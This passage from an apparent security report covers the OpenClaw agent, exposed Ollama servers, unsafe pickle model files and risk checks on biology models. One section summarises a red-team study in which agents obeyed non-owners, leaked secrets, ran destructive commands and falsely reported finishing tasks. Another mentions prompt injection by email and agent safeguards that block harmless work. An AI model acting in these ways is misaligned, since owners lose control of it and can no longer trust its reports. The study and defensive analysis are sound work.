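These percentages don't describe the whole registry. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276, because Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files exactly matched a copy archived in March, which left out everything newer or since updated. The reviewers also flagged any skill that raised a clear concern, such as one about privacy or money, which is a much lower bar than malice. The scanners may do better at catching skills that simply steal passwords. The results are still a good reason not to treat a "pass" as proof of safety.

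Stricter scanning would burden some honest authors. Steinberger reported that ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and around 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills a scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

Outsiders can also no longer fully inspect the ClawHub registry. The public archive of skill files went offline between March and June, and ClawHub stopped displaying the text of comments. Steinberger's argument that openness made OpenClaw safer is therefore weaker when applied to the registry.

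### One trusted person per agent

Steinberger set out his defence in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website with figures up to 30 April 2026. He agreed that software that runs tools and holds passwords is never "safe by default". His main argument is that he designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who can talk to the agent can also use its tools, which he considers part of the design. He says a company should give each group of people who trust one another a separate agent with separate passwords, and switch on sandboxing.

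This rule is reasonable, and many programs work the same way. Someone who hands an unlocked laptop to a stranger can't blame the laptop's maker for the result. But strangers can reach an OpenClaw agent even if nobody shares it with them. If one trusted person connects the agent to a mailbox, anyone who knows the email address can send the model text. The rule covers people who share an agent but does little against prompt injection.

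Version 2.0, released in late August, made the rule harder to follow. It added shared sessions in which several people can work with one agent (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). The developers warn that the controls on who may do what in a session are not a security boundary. The warning is honest, but many users will assume that a permission setting protects them.

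The paper *Agents of Chaos* drew the sharpest argument over what counts as normal use. Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished.

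The agents also resisted some attacks, for instance by refusing to help fake an email. The paper presents eleven case studies of failures and five of attacks that didn't work. Shapira and colleagues (2026) list ten vulnerabilities and six safe behaviours on the study's website, so they seem to have classified one case differently there.

Steinberger objected that the team had removed the guardrails and then written as if ordinary users got the same setup. The version of the paper from 23 February supports part of his complaint:

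| Steinberger's objection | The study's own account |
| --- | --- |
| The agents ran in "sudo mode" (with administrator rights) | True of some agents |
| The team disabled guardrails and gave broad shell access | Agents could run any command, with no limits on tools |
| There was no sandboxing | Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, away from personal computers |
| The paper presented this as what users get out of the box | The setup section lists the open access as the team's own choice, separate from OpenClaw's defaults |

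Steinberger is right that the settings were permissive. According to the website, the team also told the agents to help any researcher who asked, which is the opposite of having one trusted person per agent. The paper's abstract refers to "realistic deployment settings", so someone reading only the abstract could easily have got the impression he complains about.

His argument about sandboxing is weaker. The isolated virtual machines protected the researchers' own files, and an ordinary user who installed OpenClaw on a laptop didn't have even that protection. Sandboxing was "off by default", according to a May copy of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an agent with these powers talks to people its owner doesn't control, but not of how often a typical user's agent goes wrong.

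### Twelve security reports a day

Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports, or about 12 a day. The project published 535 of them as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reports that claimed a "critical" flaw were invalid more often than reports overall, at 95 out of 109, according to Steinberger. Some reporters had found only that an agent runs commands, or that a setting labelled dangerous posed a risk.

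The project decided which reports were invalid, and its rule about one trusted person affects that count. Under the rule, it can correctly close a report showing that a second person in a group chat can run commands, even though a family sharing an agent might consider that a serious flaw. Some of the 746 invalid reports may therefore have described problems that matter to users. Even if none did, the published advisories alone came to nearly five a day.

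Steinberger wrote that a security report used to be an event. A maintainer would stop other work, reproduce the flaw, fix it and publish a notice. People with other jobs can do that five times a year, but not several times a day. In January, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after receiving too many that sounded plausible but described no exploitable flaw.

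OpenClaw's maintainers responded by writing a SECURITY.md file that states what they do and don't promise, which they can point to when they close a report. The security company Trail of Bits independently recommends the same thing. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* observes that AI models without guidance rate every flaw as critical, and that project-specific documentation greatly reduces false alarms. Any small project can write such a file, though the author first has to decide who the software is meant to trust.

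Good security reports are valuable. By mid-February, AISLE's AI system had found 15 of OpenClaw's 73 disclosed flaws, one of them critical, and the company had helped fix them. Steinberger wants the security industry to give more credit for repairing flaws, since it currently rewards people for finding them instead.

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but repairs still depend on the same few people. Some of the tools that find them come from frontier labs. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic scanner that sends reports to volunteer projects before any person has reviewed them. Projects have to opt in, which is an important protection.

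VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in other people's software by November and marked only 217 as fixed, though maintainers may have repaired more than the list records. It also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner.

### From one maintainer to a foundation

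On 14 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenClaw began moving to an independent foundation, with money and technical support from OpenAI. Around the same time, O'Reilly, who had found the unprotected installations, joined the project as a security adviser.

The changes after that closely resemble ordinary practice at a software company. Steinberger used to publish each release alone. By spring he shared the job with an employee of the foundation, and each release followed a script with checks and a sign-off. Automated tests now run the agent on every proposed change, whereas previously someone had to run them on a laptop. Other programs scan the code for weaknesses before a maintainer accepts it. The team also moved many features from the core program into optional plugins, so that a flaw in one affects fewer people.

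Much of this depended on outside help. NVIDIA contributed engineers, Tencent paid for full-time maintainers, and Microsoft and GitHub supported the project through a fund for open-source security. OpenAI provided free use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. Most of the maintainers still had day jobs.

Trail of Bits later carried out a professional audit of OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI in which its engineers use AI to find flaws, check them by hand and help with repairs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's September announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical. The project fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

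Several flaws followed a few patterns. Sometimes a limit on the first step of a task did not carry over to later steps. For example, an agent allowed only to read a folder might start a second agent that can also delete files. In other cases, OpenClaw checked permission for one item and then acted on another, or kept running a long task after the owner had withdrawn access. A volunteer reviewing one small change at a time can easily miss such flaws, because each piece of code looks fine on its own.

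OpenAI paid for the programme behind the audit and also employs Steinberger, so the audit was not fully independent. Frontier labs have a similar arrangement, as they usually choose their own assessors. Still, Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect, and the 24 confirmed flaws suggest that the audit did not hide problems. An audit also covers only one version of the code for a limited time, and OpenClaw changes hundreds of times a day.

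OpenClaw got safeguards of this quality about seven months after it became widely used. It got them because it was famous enough for large companies to depend on it and want it fixed. A student whose agent has 300 users will not get engineers from NVIDIA or a free audit, but can still copy the simpler measures, such as a written statement of who the software trusts, a release script and a few automatic tests. The student can also email every user about an urgent fix much more easily.

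### The sandbox after version 2.0

OpenClaw has had a sandbox for months, and its settings are sensible. Once a user switches it on, the agent's tools run in a container that by default has no access to the network or the user's files. The user can apply it to every conversation, or only to group chats and other side conversations while the main chat keeps full access. According to the documentation shipped with the June version of OpenClaw, the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

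Like The AI Scientist's container, though, OpenClaw's sandbox protects only people who set it up. The May documentation states that sandboxing is off by default. The June text still describes it as optional and states that without it, tools run directly on the user's computer.

Version 2.0 does not seem to have changed this. In an account of the release, Pogorelec instead reports that the installer now stops if it would put OpenClaw on a network without a password, which directly addresses the unprotected installations of January.

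The best evidence about the sandbox from after the release comes from a user who tested version 2026.9.3 on a Mac. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's built-in security check warned that sandboxing was disabled, and that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) summarises an earlier post by the same user, in which the interface showed the setting "Default (Full Access)". Both summaries are machine-written and cover one person's computer, so they are weaker evidence than official documentation, but they are consistent with it.

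One argument for leaving the sandbox off is that its default settings stop the agent from looking anything up or finding the document the user asked for, so many people would switch the sandbox off on the first day. Steinberger might reasonably argue that users will leave a safe but useless assistant for a less careful one.

A compromise would be to sandbox group chats by default, because that is where people other than the owner most obviously give the agent instructions. OpenClaw already has this mode, and the example configuration in its documentation uses it. This default would not stop a malicious email the agent reads in the main chat, but it would protect users who never open the settings from one of the dangers Steinberger warns about.

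OpenAI doesn't rely on the hobbyist defaults for its own persistent agents. In a developer post about running agents like OpenClaw, it describes combining a sandbox with automatic review of the agent's actions, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring.

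## Ollama and shared model files: unsafe defaults in tools for running models

OpenClaw doesn't include a language model, so each user has to connect one. People who don't want to pay a company, or send it their private files, can run an open-weight model on their own computer. Many use Ollama, a free program made by a start-up of the same name. It downloads and starts a model with a single command.

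Suppose the student with the course chatbot runs it in Ollama on a desktop computer and wants to reach it from a laptop in the library. This requires changing one setting, but depending on where the desktop is, the change can also open the model to everyone on the internet.

### Listening on one machine or on every network

A program that accepts connections *listens* at an address. The address 127.0.0.1 means "this machine", so only programs on the same computer can connect. The address 0.0.0.0 means every network the computer is attached to. In a home, usually only devices on the household's own network can then connect, because most routers block connections from outside. On a rented cloud server, or a university network that gives each machine a public address, anyone on the internet can sometimes connect. The chatbot works the same way in all these places, so the student gets no sign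 that anything is wrong.

Ollama states that its local API "does not require authentication", so it needs no password. This is reasonable while only a student's own programs can connect. Once the server is public, anyone who finds it can list the models, use them, and add or copy others (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Strangers can run their own jobs on the student's processor, and the student pays for the electricity. They may also be able to copy a fine-tuned model that the student never meant to publish.

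Ollama also sells access to models on its own servers, and there it does require a key.

### What the default is

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. According to its documentation, it listens only on 127.0.0.1 until the user changes the setting. NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, agrees with the documentation. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data security company, says instead that Ollama listens on all networks by default.

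The confusion probably comes from Docker, a popular program for running software in containers. Ollama's command for Docker users *publishes* Ollama's port, the numbered channel on which it accepts connections. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing a port is "insecure by default" because it opens the port to the outside world as well as to the user's own machine. Someone who copies Ollama's command can end up with an open server without changing any settings. Adding "127.0.0.1:" before the port number would keep the server accessible only from the user's own machine.

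In Ollama's documentation, the answer to "How can I expose Ollama on my network?" names the setting to change but doesn't mention that there is no password. The same page shows how to reach Ollama through Nginx, a common web server, and through two services that give a home computer a public web address. None of these examples adds a password.

Other software can also undo the safe default. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, August 2026) reported that one way of setting up NVIDIA's agent software on Windows made Ollama reachable from beyond the local machine. A malicious web page could then tamper with the user's models, even if the user had never changed Ollama's settings.

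### Counting the open servers

The largest study is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. They scanned for Ollama servers over 293 days and made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines with their own internet address) in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared exactly once. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

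Other counts are much lower:

| Source | When | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | All apparent Ollama hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | Same day | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Those that answered a test question | 1,500 |
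| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers open without a password | 12,269 |
| Cornelißen, citing the security company Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |

Much of the gap comes from counting over ten months instead of one day. Many internet providers periodically change their home customers' addresses, and it is hard to identify the same machine in a scan after its address changes. A home server whose address changed every week would count as 42 hosts over 293 days. This could greatly inflate the total, since 56% of the hosts were on networks of the kind that serve homes and offices.

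Some of the hosts are also *honeypots*, decoy machines that security researchers set up to attract attackers by imitating vulnerable software. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over half of the hosts in its one-day count were in a single Amazon network, and that more than 70% of those appeared to run at least 49 services each, far more than an ordinary hobbyist would run. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the total.

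Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. This is a minimum for the number that strangers could use, because slow computers might not have replied in time. An open port alone is weak evidence of exposure, and *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) likewise counted a server as exposed only if there was evidence of both the program and a model.

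The strict counts suggest that roughly ten thousand real servers are open on a given day. Cyera's figure of about 300,000 is hard to reconcile with them, since it exceeds everything SentinelLABS saw in ten months. Claims of explosive growth may also overstate the change. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search that had returned 1,139 servers in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026. The post attributes part of the rise to better indexing by the search engine. Indexing may explain most of it, because Censys had already counted 21,100 hosts in September 2025.

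Just over 48% of the hosts SentinelLABS studied advertised that their models could use tools, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. These models can write a request to use a tool, but Ollama doesn't carry out the request. It returns it to the program that sent the prompt, so if a stranger tells an exposed model to delete a file, the deletion request goes back to the stranger's own software. The danger is real if the owner has connected the model to something else, such as a search over private documents, and left that open too. SentinelLABS found combinations of models that are typical of document search, which suggests some hosts were used for it but doesn't show how many gave access to private files.

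The evidence that strangers use these servers is stronger. Rapid7 examined the lists of models on the 7,675 servers it found in November 2026, and Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the servers (54.8%) showed signs of outside access. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address instead of a normal model library. These traces show that outsiders had changed something, but not why, or whether they took anything.

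Anthropic could repair Fable 5 centrally, but nobody can do that for these servers. Warning the owners is also hard. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, let alone identify a person to contact.

### A memory leak and a quiet repair

In 2026, Cyera found a flaw in Ollama that made an open server much more dangerous to its owner. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in a public catalogue of security flaws. A model file starts with a description of its contents, including the size of each block of numbers. Ollama used the stated size without checking it, so if the size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever else was in the computer's memory. According to NIST's entry for the flaw, the leaked data could include passwords for other services, the developer's standing instructions to the model and other users'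 conversations. A stranger could exploit the flaw on an open server without a password.

Ollama fixed the flaw quickly but told users very little. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* reports that version 0.17.1, released on 25 February, contained the fix, but that its release notes did not identify the change as a security fix. A researcher pointed out the omission the next day. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, left the request for a CVE number unanswered for two months. Echo, a company authorised to assign numbers, eventually issued one. NIST published its entry on 4 May, and Cyera published its advisory the next day.

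Users therefore had a fix for almost ten weeks before they had a public reason to install it quickly. Some developers deliberately delay disclosing a flaw so that people can update before attackers learn of it. This works poorly when updates are slow, and also for open-source software, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new code. Many organisations use software that checks their programs against the CVE catalogue, and it can't flag a flaw that has no CVE number.

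Ollama's update process adds to the delay. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and asks the user to restart. On Linux, which most servers use, the owner has to run the installer again, so the people most likely to have an open server are the least likely to get the fix automatically. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* found that only about 7% of an undated sample of 4,400 open servers ran the latest version. The version numbers show that the sample predates this flaw, but there is little reason to think owners now update more promptly. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,000 of the servers it found still had a serious flaw from 2024.

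*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) describes two more flaws, both in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows, that together could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The developers had accepted a fix on 11 May but had not released it when Hartmann wrote.

### Model files that run code

The leak depended on a bug in Ollama's code. Some model files can do harm without such a bug, because their format can hold instructions as well as numbers.

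The best-known example is *pickle*, Python's built-in way of saving data. To handle objects more complicated than lists of numbers, a pickle file stores a series of steps for rebuilding the object. Python follows these steps when it loads the file, and a step can call a function that runs commands on the computer. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, adopted pickle as its standard format. A student who loads a stranger's pickled model is therefore running a program the stranger wrote, which could copy saved passwords while the model loads.

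Python's documentation warns people to load pickle files only from sources they trust. Following this advice was easy when researchers mostly exchanged files with colleagues, but it is much harder on a hub with over three million models uploaded by strangers.

Hugging Face developed an alternative called *safetensors*. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no place for instructions that the program reading it could run. Trail of Bits audited the format's code in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file execute code.

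Safetensors makes the file safe to open, but the model inside may still give dangerous answers, and the rest of the download may still contain code. Some models come with their own Python files, which Hugging Face's main library runs only if the user explicitly agrees. In January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks described flaws that could cause three AI libraries, from Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, to run code named in a model's settings. The company had seen no attacks that used these flaws.

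Pickle has been slow to disappear. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used it. Old models stay online, and their authors often no longer maintain them.

### What Hugging Face's scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploads with an antivirus program and a tool that lists the functions a pickle file would call, without running the file. The site also shows results from outside security companies. It displays a warning on a suspicious file's page, but users can generally still download the file.

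One of those companies, Protect AI, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4% of the 1.41 million projects it covered. Few of these were attacks, because a scanner flags any file that calls a function an attacker might also use. JFrog, another company that scans the hub, said in March 2025 that its closer analysis removed 96% of existing warnings as false alarms and found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed. JFrog sells this analysis, so its figures need some caution. If they are roughly right, only about one warning in 25 points to a real danger, and a student would probably stop reading the warnings before reaching one that mattered.

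Scanners also miss real attacks. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on the hub that the scanner had not flagged. Their author had packed them in an unusual way that the scanner could not read properly, but Python still ran the harmful part. Hugging Face removed both within a day of hearing about them. The models looked more like a test than a campaign, and ReversingLabs didn't identify any victims. In December 2025, JFrog disclosed three flaws in the pickle scanner, which its developer had already fixed. Each would have let a harmful file pass as clean.

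In January 2026, the antivirus company Bitdefender reported that attackers had used Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to store thousands of versions of a malicious Android app. They made a new version about every 15 minutes, which defeats scanners that rely on matching known files.

Better scanning would help, but like ClawHub's checks on agent skills, it relies on guessing what an author intended. If the false-alarm rate is anywhere near 96%, blocking every flagged file would mostly block honest authors' work. Moving authors to safetensors avoids the guesswork because files in that format can't contain instructions.

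### Who should make the tools safe

Ollama's users have asked for a built-in password since October 2023. LeakIX lists several proposals that the developers closed or left pending, including working code from a volunteer. Ollama's founder replied that people need different kinds of login, so Ollama should focus on running models and leave access control to a *proxy*, a separate program that checks who is connecting before passing requests to Ollama.

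This is a reasonable engineering argument. A university may want to use its existing accounts, while a hobbyist needs a single key, and a badly built login system can have its own flaws. But the argument depends on users setting up the proxy. The student only wanted to use a laptop in the library, and following the Nginx example in Ollama's documentation would have given them a proxy without a password. LeakIX calls the developers' position negligence. That seems harsh for free software whose ordinary installation is private, but LeakIX is right that the developers have known about the problem for years.

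The best evidence on defaults comes from comparing tools with similar users. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a survey by the security company Intruder in early 2026. It searched for AI software at web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm" and checked which installations let anyone in:

| Tool | What it does | Found online | Open to anyone | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
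| Ollama | Runs models | 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% |
| Langflow | Builds agents from ready-made parts | 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents from ready-made parts | 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page for models | 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Open WebUI is often the chat page for a model that runs in Ollama, so the two tools share many users. Open WebUI makes the first visitor create an account. Owners can switch the login off, but almost nobody does. People who run Ollama have to add protection themselves, and about a third of the Ollama servers in Intruder's test answered a "Hello" from a stranger. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because people expect a login on a web page more than on an API, and Intruder tested Ollama differently. But such a large difference is unlikely to come from Open WebUI's users being more careful.

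Older software supports the same conclusion. LeakIX points out that the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch all once accepted connections without a password by default. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The developers of all three projects eventually concluded from experience that these defaults were unsafe and changed them. LeakIX gives no before-and-after counts, so its account doesn't show how much the changes helped.

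Redis's solution would suit Ollama. Since 2016, Redis has refused connections from other machines unless its owner has explicitly configured it to accept them. Ollama could similarly refuse to listen on every network until the user sets a password or states that they don't want one, much as OpenClaw's installer now does. This would break some existing set-ups, and developers would have to update programs that connect to Ollama so that they send the password. Some users would still go without a password, but they would do so knowingly.

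A private address is a safe default only until the user needs to connect from a second computer, which is an ordinary need. Developers have to make that connection safe too, because no individual user can do it for the others, and a warning in the documentation would be as limited as the one in The AI Scientist's README. Docker announced that version 28 of its software blocks ports the user has not published, and that most users won't notice a difference. For published ports, Docker still relies on a warning in its documentation.

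Ollama shares this problem with many other tools. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan that found 36,769 AI services of various kinds on the open internet, of which only 2% required a login at the first connection. Users still have some responsibility, since no default can protect a person who deliberately switches it off. The student can leave Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and connect to the laptop through a *VPN*, an encrypted private network between their own devices. They can also install updates promptly and choose safetensors files where the author offers them.

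PyTorch's developers made a similar change for model files in January 2025. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has accepted only numbers and a short list of harmless objects unless the user asks for the old behaviour. Some older models no longer load by default, so a student following an old tutorial may get an error and have to decide whether to trust the file. The safer mode had existed for years as an option. In April 2025, the developers disclosed a flaw in it that could let a file run code in versions before 2.6, even with that mode switched on.

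## Biology models released by university groups

Safetensors files and PyTorch's safer loading function protect users from malicious code in a downloaded model. They don't change what the model itself can do, which is the bigger worry for some biology models.

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. The cell builds each protein as a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, in an order set by its DNA, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biological AI models learn patterns in these sequences and shapes. Some make predictions, such as whether a change in a patient's DNA is likely to cause disease. Others design new molecules, such as a protein that should attach to a target a researcher has specified on a cancer cell.

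Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, according to a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Most of these models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and progress seems to depend more on good data than on computing power. University labs can therefore compete in biology, although they can't in frontier language models.

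Academics publish these models openly partly so that others can build on them. About one in five of the models in the survey is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. Academics may also have little choice. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools.

Their report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, also explains how someone could misuse such a model. A tool that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is can guide vaccine developers, but it could also help an attacker design a more harmful variant. A design on a computer is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make it in a laboratory. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review that draws on expert interviews, Teran (2026) considers the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory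 work a significant constraint.

### How many teams check for risk

Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for biology models released since about September 2024 and got roughly 34,000 results. It used one language model to discard irrelevant papers and another to extract details from the rest, which left 1,196 biology models. Its staff reviewed 72 notable ones by hand, as well as every entry that reported a safeguard.

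In the survey, a *risk assessment* is a formal process that developers followed before deciding to release the model, such as consulting biosecurity experts. A *risk-related evaluation* tests whether the model can do something dangerous. Safeguards include filters on the model's output, limits on who can use it and the removal of dangerous sequences from its training data.

The database also includes about 22 frontier language models, which account for most of the positive results. The counts in this table follow from Epoch AI's percentages and are approximate:

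| What the developers documented | All 1,196 models | Frontier language models | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 2.5% (30) | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% (28) | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% (38) | 21 | 17 |

Of the frontier language models, 95% had a documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the others. The survey probably misses some checks. A professor who consulted a biosecurity expert but didn't mention it in the paper counts as having done nothing. The manual review could remove false reports of safeguards, but it couldn't find safeguards the software had missed. These omissions are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

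### Whether the comparison is fair

Frontier labs have to test for biological risk because people can ask a general-purpose model about anything, and the labs' own thresholds cover biological weapons. Most biology models do one narrow job. Nearly half the models in Epoch AI's database are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, which is mostly useful for making drugs. Carter and Butchello's lowest risk group includes a model that predicts whether two molecules will interact. Hiring experts to attack every model like that would waste money.

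A fairer measure would be the share of risky models that someone had assessed. Epoch AI's report doesn't give this figure, and the public version of its database leaves out the safeguard information, which researchers have to request. As a rough check, suppose one in twenty of the other models, or about 59, deserved a risk assessment. Even if all 12 documented assessments were for models in that group, about 80% of the risky models would still lack one. Every risky model would have been assessed only if no more than about 1% of the models were risky and the assessments included all of them.

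The comparison with frontier labs is unfair to most university groups, but a gap in safety practices probably remains for the riskier models. A team can't know that its model is harmless without at least briefly considering how it could be misused. For most models, two sentences in the paper about the training data and the worst plausible use would be enough.

Specialist biology tools are hard to use, which has also given some protection against misuse. That protection is getting weaker, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies. An AI agent can help a person choose a tool, prepare the input and interpret the result. The agent's safeguards may block a dangerous request that the biology tool would have accepted, but Teran's interviewees said such safeguards often block harmless work too.

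### Evo 2

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it was trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all domains of life. Researchers can use it to assess whether a mutation looks harmful or to generate new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released the weights, code and training data in February 2025 with the paper *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They worked mainly at the Arc Institute and Stanford, with help from NVIDIA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the project was much bigger than most university releases.

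The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of the training data, hoping this would keep the open model from helping anyone design a human virus. Experts had raised concerns about open biology models after the first version of Evo, and Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) had called on governments in *AI and biosecurity* to evaluate advanced biology models. The team worked with these critics, three of whom became co-authors.

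Brixi and colleagues checked whether leaving certain viruses out of Evo 2's training data had worked. The model predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the effects laboratories had measured. When testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team also tested whether the model worked about equally well for people of different ancestries.

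These are good tests of the model as released, but the team warned that further training might undo the protection. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and that its predictions about such viruses improved. That result came only after Evo 2's release, whereas OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

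The exclusion still stops casual users from getting help with human viruses, and restoring the ability takes suitable data and some skill. It also leaves vaccine researchers with a model that is bad at the viruses they study. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to make it easier to restore abilities that developers have removed, so the protection may weaken over time.

A version of the Evo 2 paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Brixi and colleagues had called their safety work one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind. This is plausible, because only about nine models in Epoch AI's survey, excluding frontier language models, had any risk-related evaluation.

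### RFdiffusion3

RFdiffusion3 is a protein design model from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, whose director, David Baker, received a Nobel Prize for his work on proteins. A user describes what the protein should do, such as attach to a particular piece of DNA, and the model starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into a suitable structure.

The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) announced in December that the weights and training code were free to download. David Baker argued that discovery speeds up when researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" can use the same code as his lab. The announcement's suggested uses include designing enzymes that break down microplastics. Two months later, Rosetta Commons, the network of labs that distributes the model, offered a container with the weights already installed (*Foundry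 Docker Image Now Available*, 2026).

Neither the institute's announcement nor the release note, Rosetta Commons' *RFdiffusion3 is Now Available in foundry* (2025), mentions misuse or any check for it. The institute may have discussed the risks privately. The community has certainly considered them, since Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) announced a voluntary safety and security framework led by its own scientists. But someone who downloads RFdiffusion3 can't tell from the announcement or the release note whether anyone applied that framework to this model.

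The institute could have reasonably argued that the added risk was small. Earlier versions had been available since 2023, and experts told Teran that recent progress in the field was incremental. Many designs also fail in the laboratory. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of five proteins designed to attach to DNA did so, and that 35 of 190 designed enzymes could carry out their reaction repeatedly.

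The model is about ten times faster than its predecessor and handles many more kinds of molecule. A short written argument would have let outsiders judge whether these improvements mattered for safety.

### Checking who uses a model

Carter and Butchello propose managed access for the riskier tools. They interviewed developers and funders, held a workshop in September 2025, and arrived at four risk levels. A model's level depends mainly on how much it could help with misuse. The level goes up if the model was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

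| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A doctoral student might need only a university email address to use a level 3 model through an API. To download the model, the student would also have to confirm their identity, perhaps on a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community. For a level 4 download, the developer would check the project, for instance by asking for grant documents. The rules are looser for an API because the developer keeps control of the model.

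The proposal is stricter than it looks, because only level 1 models could be completely open. Carter and Butchello's example of level 2 is a general model trained on diverse protein or genetic sequences, without experimental validation, which sounds a lot like Evo 2. RFdiffusion3 produces new designs for many purposes, and its developers have validated some in the laboratory, so it might rank at least as high. The report doesn't rate either model, and the Evo 2 team could argue that leaving out the viruses puts their model in level 1. But on a plain reading, even the more careful of the two releases should have required registration.

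Offering a model through an API partly addresses Baker's point about researchers in Nairobi, who could use it without owning a powerful computer. Deciding who counts as a legitimate user is harder. Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, so several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria. A programmer with no institution could still qualify through a relevant group or a reasonable explanation, but a person would have to read that explanation.

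### Controlling the training data

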